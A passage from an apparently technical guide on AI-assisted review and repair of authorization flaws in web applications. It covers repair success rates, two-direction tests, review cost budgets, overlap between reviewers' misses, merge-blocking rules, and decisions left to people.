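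| What the model had to repair | Secure and working after one pass | Within four passes |
|---|---|---|
| A whole application | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The code for one requirement | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| One known flaw and its related files | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The model did better on smaller tasks, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. For a single known flaw, the model received a description of the flaw and a working attack, whereas for larger tasks it had to find the flaws itself. The comparison also covered only one application per language.

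From the second pass on, none of the known attacks worked on the PHP application, but the application failed every functional test. A pipeline that ran only the attacks would have accepted this repair.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when a model "repairs" an endpoint that was open on purpose. If it adds a membership check to the billing service's price list, no attack will succeed and new customers will no longer see any prices. Each rule in the access statement should therefore produce tests in both directions:

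```python
def test_prices_are_public(client):
    assert client.get("/prices").status_code == 200

def test_outsider_cannot_read_invoice(client):
    client.login("ben")    # a member of organization 40 only
    for org in (12, 40):
        reply = client.get(f"/orgs/{org}/invoices/7301")
        assert reply.status_code in (403, 404)
```

A repair can also be incomplete. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) tested how well models correct insecure code. The best model succeeded in 90% of cases, but 16% of all repairs removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. Models did worst when the secure version required adding code. The study covers common programming tasks, so its rates may not apply to authorization, but fixing a missing check also requires adding code.

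Cheng's tests also cover only the listed flaws, so a repair that passes them can leave another flaw in place or introduce a new one. It is reasonable to let an agent draft repairs if each draft must pass tests in both directions before it goes further.

### A budget for 220 endpoints

The median application in the benchmark by Duarte and colleagues has 220 endpoints. Suppose that an application of this size has 10 authorization flaws, that a person needs 20 minutes to check each report, and that this person's time costs $60 an hour. If each check took twice as long, all the hours below would double.

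| Plan | Model cost | Reports to read | Hours | Cost of reading | Flaws found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSENTIA, all reports | $44 | 77 | 26 | $1,540 | About 6 |
| FLINT, all definite findings | About $1 | 108 | 36 | $2,160 | 8 or 9 |
| FLINT, top group only | About $1 | 12 | 4 | $240 | About 5 |

(The FLINT report counts are scaled down from five applications with 786 endpoints. The last column applies each tool's recall on its own benchmark of known flaws, so it can't be used to rank the tools.)

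People's time costs far more than the models do, so a team that wants to save money should reduce the number of reports before it looks for a cheaper model.

Reading the reports in FLINT's top group takes less than an hour per flaw. Reading the other 96 reports takes 32 hours and finds three or four more flaws, or roughly nine hours per flaw. The next group to read should be the reports where the model cited a guard and the verifier refuted it, because that group contained both known vulnerabilities outside the top group in FLINT's test on whole applications.

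Nine hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a flaw that exposes every customer's invoices, but a long time for one that reveals only whether a file exists. A sensible plan is to read the top group immediately and the rest over the following weeks, starting with endpoints that handle the most sensitive data. ABSENTIA's confidence ratings don't help decide which reports to read first. Twelve of its 77 reports picked at random would contain about one of the six flaws.

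The access statement adds some work but should save more. If the application has 20 types of object and a person spends six minutes on the rules for each, approval takes two hours. In FLINT's test, the application with many public endpoints accounted for 29% of all definite findings. If approved rules removed a similar share here, the team would have about 31 fewer reports to read and would save ten hours. The team would save much less on an application with little public data.

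### Repeating the review

After a typical change, ABSENTIA would have to re-examine about 139 of the 220 endpoints, which would cost around $28. A team that merges 100 changes a month would therefore spend about $2,800. Running the review once each working day instead would cost between about $600 and $1,000 a month. Each daily run would cost more than a run for a single change, because a day's changes together affect more endpoints.

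The merge check and the two-account tests use so few resources that they can run on every change. The model's review can run overnight, but a new flaw may then stay in the code for up to a day. If each merge goes straight to customers, the team should have the model review new endpoints and changed access rules before the merge and the rest overnight.

The pipeline should show people only reports that are new or concern changed code. A report should stay open even if a later run doesn't find the flaw again, because a model's findings vary between runs. The team can close it once the code has changed and the matching two-account test passes. That test stays in the collection, so the same flaw will be caught if it returns.

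### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of the flaws. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If their errors are independent, the last term is also 30%, and together they miss 9% of the flaws. If the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed, together they miss 21%. If they always miss the same flaws, together they miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds cost without finding any more flaws.

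In results from Duarte and colleagues, two models from different companies both examined 27 flawed endpoints. MiniMax-M2.5 missed eight of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 5 missed five. If their errors were independent, the models would be expected to share one or two misses, but they shared four. Although the sample is small, this overlap suggests that some flaws are hard for both models.

Running the same model again helps even less. In the smaller applications, a single ABSENTIA run found 68% of the flaws, and five runs together found 75%. If the runs were independent, five would find 1 − 0.32⁵, or 99.7%.

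When two reviewers check the same code, keeping every report from either one adds false alarms, while keeping only the reports they agree on misses real flaws. When Yang and colleagues required two separate FLINT certificates to agree, the share of repaired endpoints flagged fell from 27.2% to 23.0%, but the share of vulnerable endpoints flagged also fell, from 85.2% to 81.0%.

### When the same model writes and reviews the code

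*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that review is especially weak when models from one family both write and review the code. These models share their design and training data, so they may share blind spots. Without an outside specification, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. This is a hypothesis rather than a measurement, but it fits authorization well. A model that wrote `login_only` on the assumption that any logged-in user may read invoices may make the same assumption when it reviews the code.

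*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws other than missing access control in their own code. When asked to review 89 pieces of code that they had written and a solver had proved vulnerable, the models recognized 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21.3%. A review by the same model that wrote the code is therefore still quite useful.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 21.3% comes from shared errors, because no other model reviewed the same code. The miss rate for authorization could also be higher. The solver could prove these flaws from the code, whereas a missing authorization check is a flaw only under a particular policy.

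A team can make shared errors less likely by giving the reviewer different information, not just by using a different model. The approved statement supplies the intended rule, the verifier traces where each value comes from, and the two-account test shows what the application does. None of these depends on a model's opinion that a check looks right, but they can still fail together if the approved rule is wrong.

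### What should block a merge, and what a clean report means

Developers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them all, and an agent may "fix" every one. A pipeline that blocked a merge for every definite finding by FLINT would stop about half of all new endpoints. It would be better to block only in three cases:

- An endpoint declares no approved rule.
- A two-account test shows an access that the statement forbids.
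- A change gives more people access and nobody has approved it.

A program can decide each of these by fixed rules if the statement is precise enough. All other reports go into the ordered list for people to read.

A report with no findings can also mislead. Suppose an application had 10 flaws, the review had an independent 85% chance of detecting each, and the team repaired every flaw the review reported. The next report may well be clean, but the chance that the review found all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so there is about an 80% chance that at least one flaw remains. If the review tends to miss the same kinds of flaw, the figure would change, but a clean report would still be poor evidence that the whole application is free of flaws.

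The report should therefore show what the review covered. For each endpoint, it should give the rule that applies, the lines that enforce it, and the requests the application refused when tested with two accounts. It should also list the endpoints no agent read and the guards the verifier couldn't reach a decision about. A program should compile this list from its own records rather than from the agents' claims.

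### Which decisions should stay with a person?

| Decision | What tools can do | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read or change an object | Draft rules and point out where the code and the documentation disagree | Which rule is right, and which data is public |
| A change to the rules | Show who gains or loses access | Whether to allow any change that gives someone more access |
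| A reported flaw | Attack a test copy and order the reports | Whether a confirmed access is intended |
| A repair | Write it and run tests in both directions | Whether to remove access that customers already use |
| A release | List what the review didn't cover | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The person responsible for the data should approve the rule, and this is often not the developer waiting for the merge. For invoices, it could be the head of accounts. The approver needs to read the rule and a few examples, but not the code.

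If a test shows that Ben can download other organizations' invoices through `export_invoice`, someone has to decide whether to switch off the export until it's fixed, and that decision can't wait for the normal process. A tool can prepare the switch and count the customers who use the export, but it can't weigh their inconvenience against the leak on the company's behalf. The team should choose in advance who makes this decision.
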